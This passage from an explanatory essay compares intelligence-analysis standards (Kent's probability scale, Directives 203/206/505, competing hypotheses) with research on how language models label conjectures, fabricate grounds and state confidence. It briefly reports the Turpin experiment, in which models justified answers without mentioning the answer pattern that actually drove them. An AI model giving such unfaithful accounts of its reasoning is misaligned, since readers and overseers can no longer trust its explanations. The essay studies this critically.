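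Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which increases when people have to act quickly. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

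Software designed to diagnose patients at triage could therefore count as a medical device, although triage is where o1 had its largest advantage over physicians. This wouldn't ban the software, but its maker might need to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that includes language models. It has since received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

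## How do intelligence analysts separate evidence from judgement?

Intelligence analysts try to explain and predict the actions of foreign governments and armed groups, which usually want to keep their activities secret. Martin (2026) points out in *AI and Expertise* that a US policymaker can't sit in on another country's deliberations, so intelligence services recruit informants, photograph missile sites and intercept messages. These methods give a partial picture, and somebody may have arranged it to mislead. Doctors also work from incomplete information, but their patients rarely falsify test results.

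Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, illustrated the difference between evidence and judgement with a briefing on aerial photographs. The briefer first says that a new airfield has a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs show. He then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield. Somebody knows whether that is true, but the briefer has to infer it. Finally, he says that the owners will probably turn it into a base for long-range bombers, although they may not have decided yet. A strict grounding rule would allow only the first statement, but a general needs the other two to judge whether the airfield is a threat.

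### Two failures in opposite directions

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

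The chemical weapons estimate depended on a chain of inferences. Satellite photographs of ammunition depots showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons, then that it had started making them again, and then that it had added much of its supposed stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes in the past year. But the trucks also had innocent uses, such as fighting fires. The commission found that activity may have seemed to increase only because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

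Doubt builds up quickly in a chain of inferences. Suppose a conclusion is true only if three steps are all right, and each step is 75% likely if the ones before it are right. The probability that all three are right is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. An analyst who treats each "likely" step as settled before taking the next will report as likely a conclusion that is probably false.

The biological weapons estimate was wrong for a different reason. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. US agencies relied heavily on German reports of what he said, and the CIA later concluded that he had made it up. A strict grounding rule might well have blocked the inference from the trucks, but it would have allowed the claim about the laboratories because a source had described them.

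The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, found almost the opposite fault. It thought the most important failure before the attacks of September 11, 2001, was a lack of imagination. Yet some officials had already thought of terrorists using aircraft as weapons. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour had worried his flight instructors.

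The main gap was in the work that should follow a guess. According to the commission, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. It also had not listed the signs of such a plot, like suspects learning to fly large jets, so nobody had instructions to look for them. In Peirce's terms, the hypothesis never got onto the docket of cases to be tried. The commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

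An assistant limited to its documents could have repeated the Phoenix agent's written suspicion, but it couldn't have suggested that Moussaoui's arrest might be part of the same plot. That connection looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the agencies had many other warnings, most of which led nowhere. Still, listing signs to look for takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to believe the hypothesis.

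### What the US directives require

Congress responded in 2004 by requiring that someone be responsible for the quality of intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set common standards in 2007. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, it revised them in January 2015 and June 2023. The main text of the current Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), dates from the 2015 revision. Later amendments include annual training for analysts.

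Suppose satellite photographs show a new, guarded building beside a foreign tractor factory, and a paid informer says it makes missile engines. The table applies some of the directive's requirements to this case.

| Directive 203 tells analysts to | In the factory case |
|---|---|
| describe the quality of their sources | The informer has not been inside and is paid for each report. |
| express and explain uncertainty | The building is likely to make missile engines, but no photograph shows the inside. |
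| separate information from assumptions and judgements | The guards are information. That they are protecting secret work is an assumption. That the building makes missile engines is a judgement. |
| assess plausible alternatives | It may be a new tractor workshop, or a decoy. |
| name signs that would change the judgement | Finished tractors leaving the building would count against missile engines. |

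The directive defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and should explain the consequences if it is wrong. If the Iraq estimate had done this for the tanker trucks, its readers could have seen how much depended on them.

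Analysts must also keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported the judgement is. An analyst with one dubious informer might call missile engines "likely" but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive forbids putting both in the same sentence because wording such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can confuse readers.

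These rules allow inference. Directive 203 says that analysts should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An assistant that answers "the documents do not settle this" and stops there would follow an entailment rule but fall short of the directive's standard.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly, and whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. If a source's relevance is clear only in combination with another source, the text must explain the connection. A citation in an intelligence report can therefore identify part of the analyst's reason for a judgement, whereas the checking programs described earlier mostly require the source to establish the sentence by itself.

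The directive also tells analysts to cite the most original suitable source, and strongly encourages a short statement about which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict one another. These practices could expose a case like Curveball's, where many separate reports came from one man. They can't show whether the man is lying, so the quality of a source needs its own description.

In a crisis, however, analysts may send out a report without all its citations, provided they reissue it with full citations within 30 days. Agencies also remove the sourcing from reports they release to the public. ODNI includes both 203 and 206 in its list of *Intelligence Community Directives*, but notes that the agencies' policies are under review to make sure they comply with "Executive direction".

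### Kent's probability words

Directive 203 also fixes the meaning of words such as "likely", something Kent had tried to do decades earlier. In March 1951, an estimate he had helped prepare called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what each had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

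Kent and a colleague drew up a scale of words with numerical ranges, which he described in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. The table compares their scale with the one in Directive 203.

| Kent's term | Kent's range | Directive 203's nearest term | Directive's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| n/a | n/a | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
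| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| n/a | n/a | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Kent never got his whole profession to adopt his scale. He called himself and his allies "mathematicians" and his opponents "poets", because they objected to tying good English words to numbers. Directive 203 is largely consistent with the mathematicians' approach, since analysts who express a likelihood in words must use the directive's terms.

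A fixed scale lets analysts check one another, and lets anyone check later whether about two thirds of the "likely" events happened. It doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right or that readers will take the words as the writer meant them. On this scale, the 42% conclusion of the three-step chain is "unlikely", although every step was "likely".

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Kent's scale helps an analyst report a probability but not arrive at one. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer described an eight-step method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Like Chamberlin, he worried that people look mainly for evidence that suits a favourite explanation, a habit called confirmation bias. ACH therefore requires analysts to compare every explanation with every piece of evidence.

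1. List the possible hypotheses. In the factory case, the building might make missile engines, make tractors, or be a decoy to frighten a neighbouring country. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and recommends asking a group of analysts with different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments.
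3. Make a matrix and rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. One common scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against each.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the less likely ones.
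8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

| Evidence | Missile engines | Tractors | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards patrol the building | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| The informer says it makes missile engines | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Trains deliver steel | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A missile engineer has visited twice | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| The building uses little electricity | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Total of the minus scores | −2 | −4 | 0 |

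The steel fits all three hypotheses equally well, so the analyst deletes it in step 4. In step 5, she adds up only the minus scores, and the decoy ranks first because nothing counts against it. Step 6 is more useful here. If the building has its own generator, she can infer almost nothing from the low electricity use, and without that row the decoy and the missile engines tie at zero. She should check for a generator before she reports anything.

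The example also shows that the result of ACH can depend on how the evidence is scored. Once the steel evidence is removed, all the scores add up to +4 for missile engines and +3 for the decoy, so the winner depends on whether supporting evidence counts. A hypothesis can also win because it fits many different findings. A decoy is supposed to look like the real thing, so most evidence for a missile factory fits a decoy as well. ACH also doesn't require the analyst to ask how often governments build decoy factories, whereas the refrigeration engineer would have started from how common each fault is.

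### Does the method improve judgement?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them new to the job, to two groups. One group was trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other could work as it liked. The analysts read about a detained man from an invented region with four tribes. They learned the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of these the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

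| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error of each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the characteristics | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average. The first three differences between the groups could be chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. The fourth difference is large. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

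Dhami and colleagues found that 80% of the analysts without ACH drew up a similar matrix anyway, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Most of those with ACH ignored the advice to count only the evidence against each hypothesis.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities just enough to make them add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Also averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

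The task supplied the hypotheses and all the numbers, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of explanations or handle dubious sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, varied the reliability of the evidence and again found no advantage for ACH. Results on confirmation bias are mixed. Lehner and colleagues found in a small 2008 study that ACH reduced it in non-analysts but not in analysts, and Whitesmith found no reduction in 2019.

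The eight steps may still be worth following because they leave a record. A reader who sees the matrix can notice that everything depends on the electricity, or ask why nobody listed a fourth hypothesis. But telling an assistant to "use ACH" may not improve its conclusions.

### Language models under the same standards

In January 2025, ODNI applied its analytic standards to AI in Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*. Where relevant, agencies must design and use AI so that their staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain responsible for any analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Agencies must also keep outputs traceable to the input data as far as practicable. Directive 505, like Directive 203, does not ban hypotheses.

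An assistant under an entailment rule could help an analyst meet the citation requirements, but the analyst would have to think of the alternatives herself. If she didn't, the report would not meet Directive 203 even though every sentence had a source.

Federal News Network reports that a standard ODNI signed in December 2024 explains how to cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. MeriTalk adds that it covers generative AI tools. These citations show where a claim came from, but one report's AI-written conjecture could still become the next report's cited source, much as hospital coding can turn "probable ehrlichiosis" into ehrlichiosis. Directive 206's preference for the most original source offers some protection if analysts follow the citation back.

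Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operations prevent it. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University recommends more detailed disclosure that separates AI contributions from human ones and describes the prompts. The CIA (2026) published this research note in its journal without endorsing her views. Pfaff worries that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may accept too readily, especially under time pressure. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson (2026) similarly worries that digital platforms make restraint harder to sustain by rewarding speed.

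Pfaff's recommendation is sensible, but readers need to know whether a statement is a judgement as well as whether AI wrote it. They can't infer one from the other, because a model can copy a runway length correctly from a report and a human analyst can guess.

Pfaff also argues that language models can't generate new knowledge, and cites a model's own answer to that question as support. That is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself could be wrong, and AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems count against her claim. Her proposals to use dissent, several different models and audit logs don't depend on this claim.

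There is still no settled method for checking a model against Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* poses this as a research question for the US Air Force. The Belfer Center (2024) had earlier called for an update to the directive clarifying who owns an analysis that AI has helped to write.

The closest large test of the techniques themselves was done outside intelligence work. In *Before the Action*, Zhong (not the Zhong of *IdeaTaste*), Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 documents, including accident investigations, financial analyses and scientific papers, and reconstructed the evidence in each, leaving out the conclusions. Fifteen language models then proposed hypotheses from that evidence. In one condition they answered directly, and in another they could choose from 12 structured techniques adapted from a handbook that Heuer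 co-wrote, including ACH.

The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. Stronger models didn't consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. One fault Zhong and colleagues observed was "candidate compression", in which good candidates can drop out as the model works through the steps.

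When answering directly, the three best models also produced hypotheses that were rated higher than those GPT-5.4 had extracted from the experts' own documents. Another language model judged the hypotheses, and its ranking of the models agreed closely with human experts' ranking. But it judged how well grounded, insightful and useful the hypotheses were, so a list could win without containing the true cause. The models could also pick their own techniques, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH. An agency that wants its assistant to use ACH would have to test it on that particular model, with cases where the true explanation eventually became known.

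## How can a labelled conjecture be told from a fabrication?

An intelligence report may say that a building is "likely" used to make missile engines, or it may quote an informer who never existed. Both go beyond what any document establishes, but only the second deceives the reader about the evidence. Two questions separate the cases: whether the stated grounds are real, and whether the wording shows if the claim is an observation, a deduction or a guess. The answers are independent, so a guess about the cold store has four possible combinations.

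| | Worded as a guess | Worded as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real grounds | Labelled conjecture: "The new timer may be at fault, because the warming began about ten hours after its replacement." | Overclaiming: "The new timer caused the warming, which began about ten hours after its replacement." |
| Invented grounds | Hedged fabrication: "The new timer may be at fault, because its display showed a 90-minute defrost." | Plain fabrication: "The new timer caused the warming. Its display showed a 90-minute defrost." |

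The word "may" hedges the claim that the timer is faulty but not the invented display reading, so the manager would still believe that somebody had read the display. In the engineer's calculation, a real reading like that raised the probability of the timer explanation to 95%, so a manager who trusted the invented one could reasonably ignore the "may".

Overclaiming is a smaller fault than fabrication. The cited evidence exists, so a reader can look it up and see that it is weaker than the claim. An editor can fix an overclaim by adding "may", but rewording can't supply the missing display reading.

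"Grounds" here means what a source supposedly shows, as well as the source itself. When GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest dose of ibuprofen, it cited a real study but invented the grounds, because the study hadn't examined safety. A bare "perhaps it was the timer" invents nothing, but it isn't a labelled conjecture in the full sense because it gives the manager nothing to check.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives a similar account of the fault. It distinguishes text that rests on evidence from text that a model produces only from what it learned in training. Both are necessary, but the model fails when it presents the second kind as the first. This definition covers both overclaiming and fabrication, which need different repairs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that most tests check only whether an answer is accurate, so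 they count a confident error and a suitably hedged error the same.

*TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, scores three faults separately when a model answers a question that the image can't settle. The first is asserting a premise that the image doesn't support. The second is drawing a conclusion that wouldn't follow even from true premises. The third is "epistemic surrender", as in "I don't know, but the answer is X". One response can have all three.

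The two questions don't identify conclusions that don't follow from their grounds. "The timer may be at fault, because the supplier reported no outage" is a bad conjecture because the ground barely supports the conclusion, but it isn't a fabrication, because the ground is real and the conclusion is labelled as a conjecture.

### A checking procedure

Grading a conjecture therefore requires checking the five conditions for a legitimate explanatory inference as well as asking the two questions. A reader, or a program with access to the sources, can check the conditions in this order.

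1. Verify each premise in its source. For a quotation, this means finding the words.
2. Find the step from the premises to the conclusion. If the answer doesn't state it, ask for it.
3. Compare the wording with the strength of that step.
4. Look for serious rivals that the answer leaves out.
5. Look for an observation that would count against the conclusion.

The first step in telling a labelled conjecture from a fabrication has to happen outside the answer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were and compared this with whether they were right. They report an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so wrong answers usually received more confidence than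 correct ones.

Mason and Anand also prove, under stated assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only the text can't reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible fabrication. A measure of the model's uncertainty about each token did better, with an AUC of 0.757. This measure is useful for deciding which premises to check first, but checking them still requires opening the work order.

Suppose the assistant gives the cold-store manager this paragraph, with numbers added for reference:

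> (1) The work order reads "Replaced defrost timer, Sat 16:00". (2) The warming therefore began about ten hours after the repair. (3) The new timer may be running the defrost too long, which would heat the coils while the cooling was off, and reading its setting would test this. (4) The temperature probe was working normally, because the readings rose and fell smoothly. (5) The manual page seems to warn that new timers of this make often run long.

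| Claim | Are the grounds real? | Does the wording fit? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quotation | Yes, the work order contains these words. | Yes | Keep it |
| 2. Entailed conclusion | Yes, the work order and the log give the two times. | Yes, subtraction justifies a flat statement. | Keep it |
| 3. Labelled hypothesis | Yes, the documents record the repair and explain defrosting. | Yes, "may" marks a guess. | Keep it and add rivals |
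| 4. Unlabelled hypothesis | Yes, the log shows a smooth rise and fall. | No, a faulty probe could still have produced it. | Add "probably" |
| 5. Hedged false citation | No, the page contains no such warning. | The hedge is beside the point. | Delete it |

An entailment check would fail claims 3, 4 and 5 alike, although they need three different edits.

Claim 3 passes both questions but falls short at the fourth step, because it doesn't mention the fan or the compressor. *Discourse Structure as an Interpretable Signal for Detecting Hallucinated Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists omitted alternatives among the faults that fluent reasoning can hide. Claim 4 makes the omission worse by removing a rival explanation without acknowledgement. On the engineer's revised figures, the chance of a faulty probe is only 8%, so "the probe was probably working" would be a sound inference, which a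 second probe could test.

Claim 5 does the most damage, even though it is worded cautiously. Suppose a real warning from the manufacturer would quadruple the engineer's odds that the timer was at fault, raising her probability from 29% to 62%. If "seems to" makes her only half believe that the warning exists, her probability still rises to about 46%, when it should have stayed at 29%. Hedging about a source is appropriate when there is a real difficulty, such as a smudge on the work order that makes "16:00" hard to read. Here the assistant had the whole page, and nothing on it was unclear.

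### Asserting and conjecturing

The label matters, according to philosophers of language, because assertion and conjecture are different speech acts, or things people do by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) says that a speaker who asserts something claims that it holds. Timothy Williamson's rule is that people must assert only what they know, so the engineer shouldn't say "the timer caused this" at 29%, or even at 67%. Other philosophers require only that the claim be true, or that the speaker believe it or have good reason for it.

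Conjecture has a different rule. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed in 1979 that someone who conjectures something expresses the belief that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe it. Someone who offers a conjecture about the timer therefore also claims that the evidence gives some reason to suspect it. That claim can be false, and the speaker is as responsible for it as for any other assertion. If the only reason offered is an invented display reading, the speaker has made a false statement about the evidence, however tentative the conclusion.

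It is less clear how much reason a conjecture needs. If a conjecture must be more likely true than false, the timer explanation, at 29%, doesn't qualify, and the engineer can only offer it as a hypothesis worth testing. The label should be something like "worth checking first" rather than "probably".

*Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) challenges the idea that flat statements always need this much support. Its main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of pairs of oppositely charged particles. He knew of strong evidence against this, including Charles Barkla's X-ray scattering experiments, and told a colleague in 1910 that it was merely the best model available. In 1912 an experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals refuted it.

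Bragg's conclusion was false, the total evidence didn't justify it, and he didn't really believe it. Dang and Bright think he was still right to publish, because science advances when people pursue competing ideas. Bragg and Barkla had used X-rays of different energies, and their conflicting results helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced.

Dang and Bright suggest a looser rule for scientific papers. Under this rule, scientists may put forward a conclusion that would be justified if the only evidence were their latest study, properly conducted, and the earlier work their field expects them to consult. They can therefore publish a conclusion that the wider evidence counts against.

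This rule depends on readers who know how to interpret a journal article. Dang and Bright apply a different standard to what scientists tell policymakers and the public, and they warn that a layperson who read only specialist journals might conclude that scientists often report falsehoods. The cold-store manager is in the layperson's position. Nothing else in an assistant's reply shows whether an unqualified sentence is a finding or a proposal, so the wording, or at least a heading such as "Possible causes", has to make that clear. The looser rule also doesn't excuse invented evidence, since Dang and Bright set fraud aside and Bragg's experiments were real.

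### Does it matter whether the model cares about the truth?

In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt, who also criticised Peirce's formula for abduction, argued that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination" does. "Hallucination" suggests that perception has gone wrong, but on their view the model produces true and false statements in the same way, by generating convincing text.

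Their charge is about the speaker's attitude to the truth. But a reader can answer both questions about a conjecture without knowing that attitude, just as testing the timer gives the same result whoever suggested it.

Indifference matters more for the label, because a speaker who doesn't care whether a claim is true may not care whether hedging it is warranted. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared texts by language models, human experts and human non-experts, and counted "performed" markers of hesitancy separately from genuine ones. The density of performed markers was 0.114 for the models, 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts. A model's "perhaps" may therefore be partly a habit of style, which is why the third step of the procedure checks the wording against the evidence instead of simply giving credit for a hedge.

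### Making explanations compete

Boris Galitsky has tried to automate the search for rival explanations. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's explanation, generates alternatives, and has several logic-based checkers compare them. For a patient with a fever and a rash, for example, the checkers compare measles with scarlet fever. The program labels the original explanation a hallucination if the estimated probability that a rival defeats it is above 0.5.

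Galitsky tested the method on sets of 1,000 questions and answers, half of which contained errors he had inserted by attaching random, incompatible details. Adding rivals raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.87 and cut the false-positive rate from 14% to 9%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more errors with fewer false alarms.) But a random clashing detail is probably easier to notice than a plausible wrong cause. Before he inserted them, such errors also appeared in under 1% of items. At a 9% false-positive rate, 1,000 answers with ten errors would produce about 89 false alarms.

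The definition has a more basic problem, because an explanation can turn out to be worse than a rival even when nobody made anything up. The engineer's timer explanation stopped being the best one as soon as her colleague mentioned the compressor. By Galitsky's definition, it could become a hallucination at that moment, although every document supporting it was genuine.

A defeated explanation may even be the right one to check first if it is easier to test, as Peirce argued. Galitsky gives the example of a computer that won't start, and suggests that it may make sense to check the cable first even though the power supply is the likelier cause.

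Competing explanations also do little to expose invented facts. The paper describes a model that made up surnames for the poet Pushkin's two grandmothers. Genealogical records showed that the names were wrong, so no competing explanation was needed.

A follow-up by Galitsky and a colleague, *An Information-Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2025), comes closer to giving good conjectures a category of their own. It scores a claim c against a source S as follows:

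IG\*(c, S) = IG(c, S) + λL(H)

IG(c, S) measures how far the claim moves a reader's beliefs from what the source supports. H is the simplest extra hypothesis that would connect the source to the claim, L(H) is the complexity of that hypothesis in bits, and λ sets the weight given to complexity. A claim stated in the source scores close to zero on both terms. A claim that goes well beyond the source but needs only a simple hypothesis counts as a legitimate elaboration. As the hypothesis becomes more complex, the claim becomes a speculative leap and finally a hallucination. In tests that again used inserted errors, adding rivals raised the average F1 from 0.80 to 0.86.

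Much depends on how the program measures complexity. The paper proposes using search engines, so that a hypothesis's complexity falls by one bit each time the number of results doubles. A phrase with a million results would be rated about ten bits simpler than one with a thousand. This gives an advantage to whatever people often write. The paper's main example is GPT-5.1's claim that walking in cold seawater can bring on gout. The paper treats this claim as medically unfounded but also calls it a widely circulating misconception, and such a misconception will have plenty of search results.

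The scoring also penalizes real discoveries. The penalty is highest when an explanation needs both a new entity and a new rule about what it does. The correct explanation for the illness of the two Missouri farmers, whose doctors suspected ehrlichiosis, needed both because nobody had yet described the virus that caused it.

Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, treats unsupported ideas more favourably, as improbable hypotheses to test. In the main example, an engineer asks whether a chemical reactor could regulate its own temperature without external controls. A model's answer is that hot spots would migrate along the catalyst and even out the heat, a claim no accepted theory supports. The engineer treats this as a suggestion, and the laws of physics rule it out. But the search leads to a different design, with a catalyst that varies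 along the reactor and inserts that conduct heat away.

In a test that started from 30 questions, the full method found at least one hypothesis that satisfied all the constraints for 67% of the faulty answers, compared with 31% when the program only filtered out violations. Galitsky acknowledges that the sample is small and that the method needs human judgement and detailed rules about each subject. Relabelling helped in the reactor example because the model had presented an idea as a fact, but it wouldn't have helped if the model had cited a temperature measurement that nobody took.

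### Reasoning only from audited premises

*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check premises before the model reaches a conclusion. One prompt has the model list the facts and assumptions it needs. Another has it mark each as supported or missing, using only the question and what it clearly implies. A final prompt has it answer from the supported premises alone. If an essential premise is missing, the model gives a conditional answer or explains why an exact one isn't possible.

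Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that a perfect audit keeps every unsupported premise out of the reasoning. This follows almost directly from the design, because the model reasons only from premises that passed. Their result for imperfect audits is more informative. For a single premise, it says that the audit's mistakes add at most this much to the expected error:

β × P(unsupported) × P(used if it gets through) + α × P(needed) × Δ

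Here β is the chance that the audit passes an unsupported premise, α is the chance that it rejects a supported one, and Δ is the most that losing a needed premise can add to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a premise has a 20% chance of being unsupported, the audit passes 10% of unsupported premises, and the model uses half of those. The first part is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.01. If the audit also rejects 30% of supported premises, the best answer needs this premise 80% of the time, and Δ is 0.5, the second part is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.12. With these invented numbers, rejecting supported premises could add twelve times as much error as passing unsupported ones.

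The experiments used three small models and three sets of mathematical word problems. Mistral-7B got 48%, 64% and 74% of the problems right, which was 4–8% better than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The 45% gain the paper highlights is relative to a different method, which often did worse than ordinary prompting. The strongest model, Phi-3.5, improved only slightly. A word problem normally supplies everything needed for its one correct answer, so these results are about deduction and don't show how an audit affects explanation.

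In the cold store, the outcome would depend on how the model classified the timer's setting. The manager wants to infer the setting, but a model listing what its explanation needs would probably include "the timer was set too long" as an assumption and then mark it missing. It could still answer, "If the timer was set to a long defrost, that would account for the warming." This is true and fairly useful, but it gives no reason to suspect the timer. An audit for explanatory work should therefore be strict about observations and leave hypotheses to the later steps.

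Abdaljalil and colleagues concede that the method relies on the model's own judgement of what is supported, which may be too strict or too lenient. Mason and Anand's finding about confidence is a good reason to leave that judgement to a checker that can open the documents.

### Reasons made up afterwards

A model can give good reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and others, which Abdaljalil and colleagues cite, models saw worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". They then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

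A reader who checks everything can still treat such a rationale as an argument. The ten hours between the repair and the warming are some evidence that the timer was at fault, whether or not they prompted the model to mention it. The reader can check the claim "The work order gives reason to suspect the timer" against the documents, but can't check "I suspected the timer because of the work order", which describes the model's own thinking and may be false. A labelled conjecture needs only the claim about the documents.

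But a fluent model might make an equally persuasive case for the fan. The manager can guard against this by asking it to argue for each rival explanation as well as it can from the same documents. Asking again without the work order, as in the control cases of the proposed experiment, would help show whether the model's conclusion depended on the repair.

### Expertise that nobody can cite

The procedure can also be unfair to people who know more than they can explain. Suppose the refrigeration engineer glances at the temperature log and says "that's a defrost", but can't say what in the curve makes her think so. She fails the second step, because she has stated no inference to inspect. She would also fail a test set by the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, whose view Dang and Bright describe. He holds that scientists discussing research in progress should be able to explain their justification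 to anyone who asks. Yet if she had been right about the last forty such logs, it would be foolish to ignore her.

Her record is also a reason to take her conjecture seriously. "It looks like a defrost to me, and I've been right about forty of these" doesn't explain how she reached that conclusion, but the manager can ask her employer about the forty. That answers the first question, and "it looks like" answers the second.

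An assistant can't write "in my experience", because it would be citing years of work on freezers that it never did. It could cite a measured record of its own diagnoses if somebody had kept one. Otherwise it can say "This pattern is typical of a long defrost, but I have no source for that", and the manager can ask the engineer whether the pattern is typical.

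## Do uncertainty labels work?

A label such as "this is a guess" or "about 70% likely" protects the cold-store manager only if the assistant puts it on the right claims and the manager heeds it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, and models have done better at placing labels than readers have at heeding them.

### Ten claims, seven of them true

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. Suppose three assistants each make the same ten claims about the cold store, and seven are true.

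| Assistant | Stated confidence | Claims that were true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| B | 100% for five, 40% for the other five | 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0.12 |
| C | 90% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated, and C is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But only B's labels help the manager decide what to check, because all three false claims are among the five that B put at 40%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls this quality sensitivity and distinguishes it from calibration. The Brier score, where lower is better, accounts for both.

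### How well stated confidence tracks facts

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, asking for a probability with each answer. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

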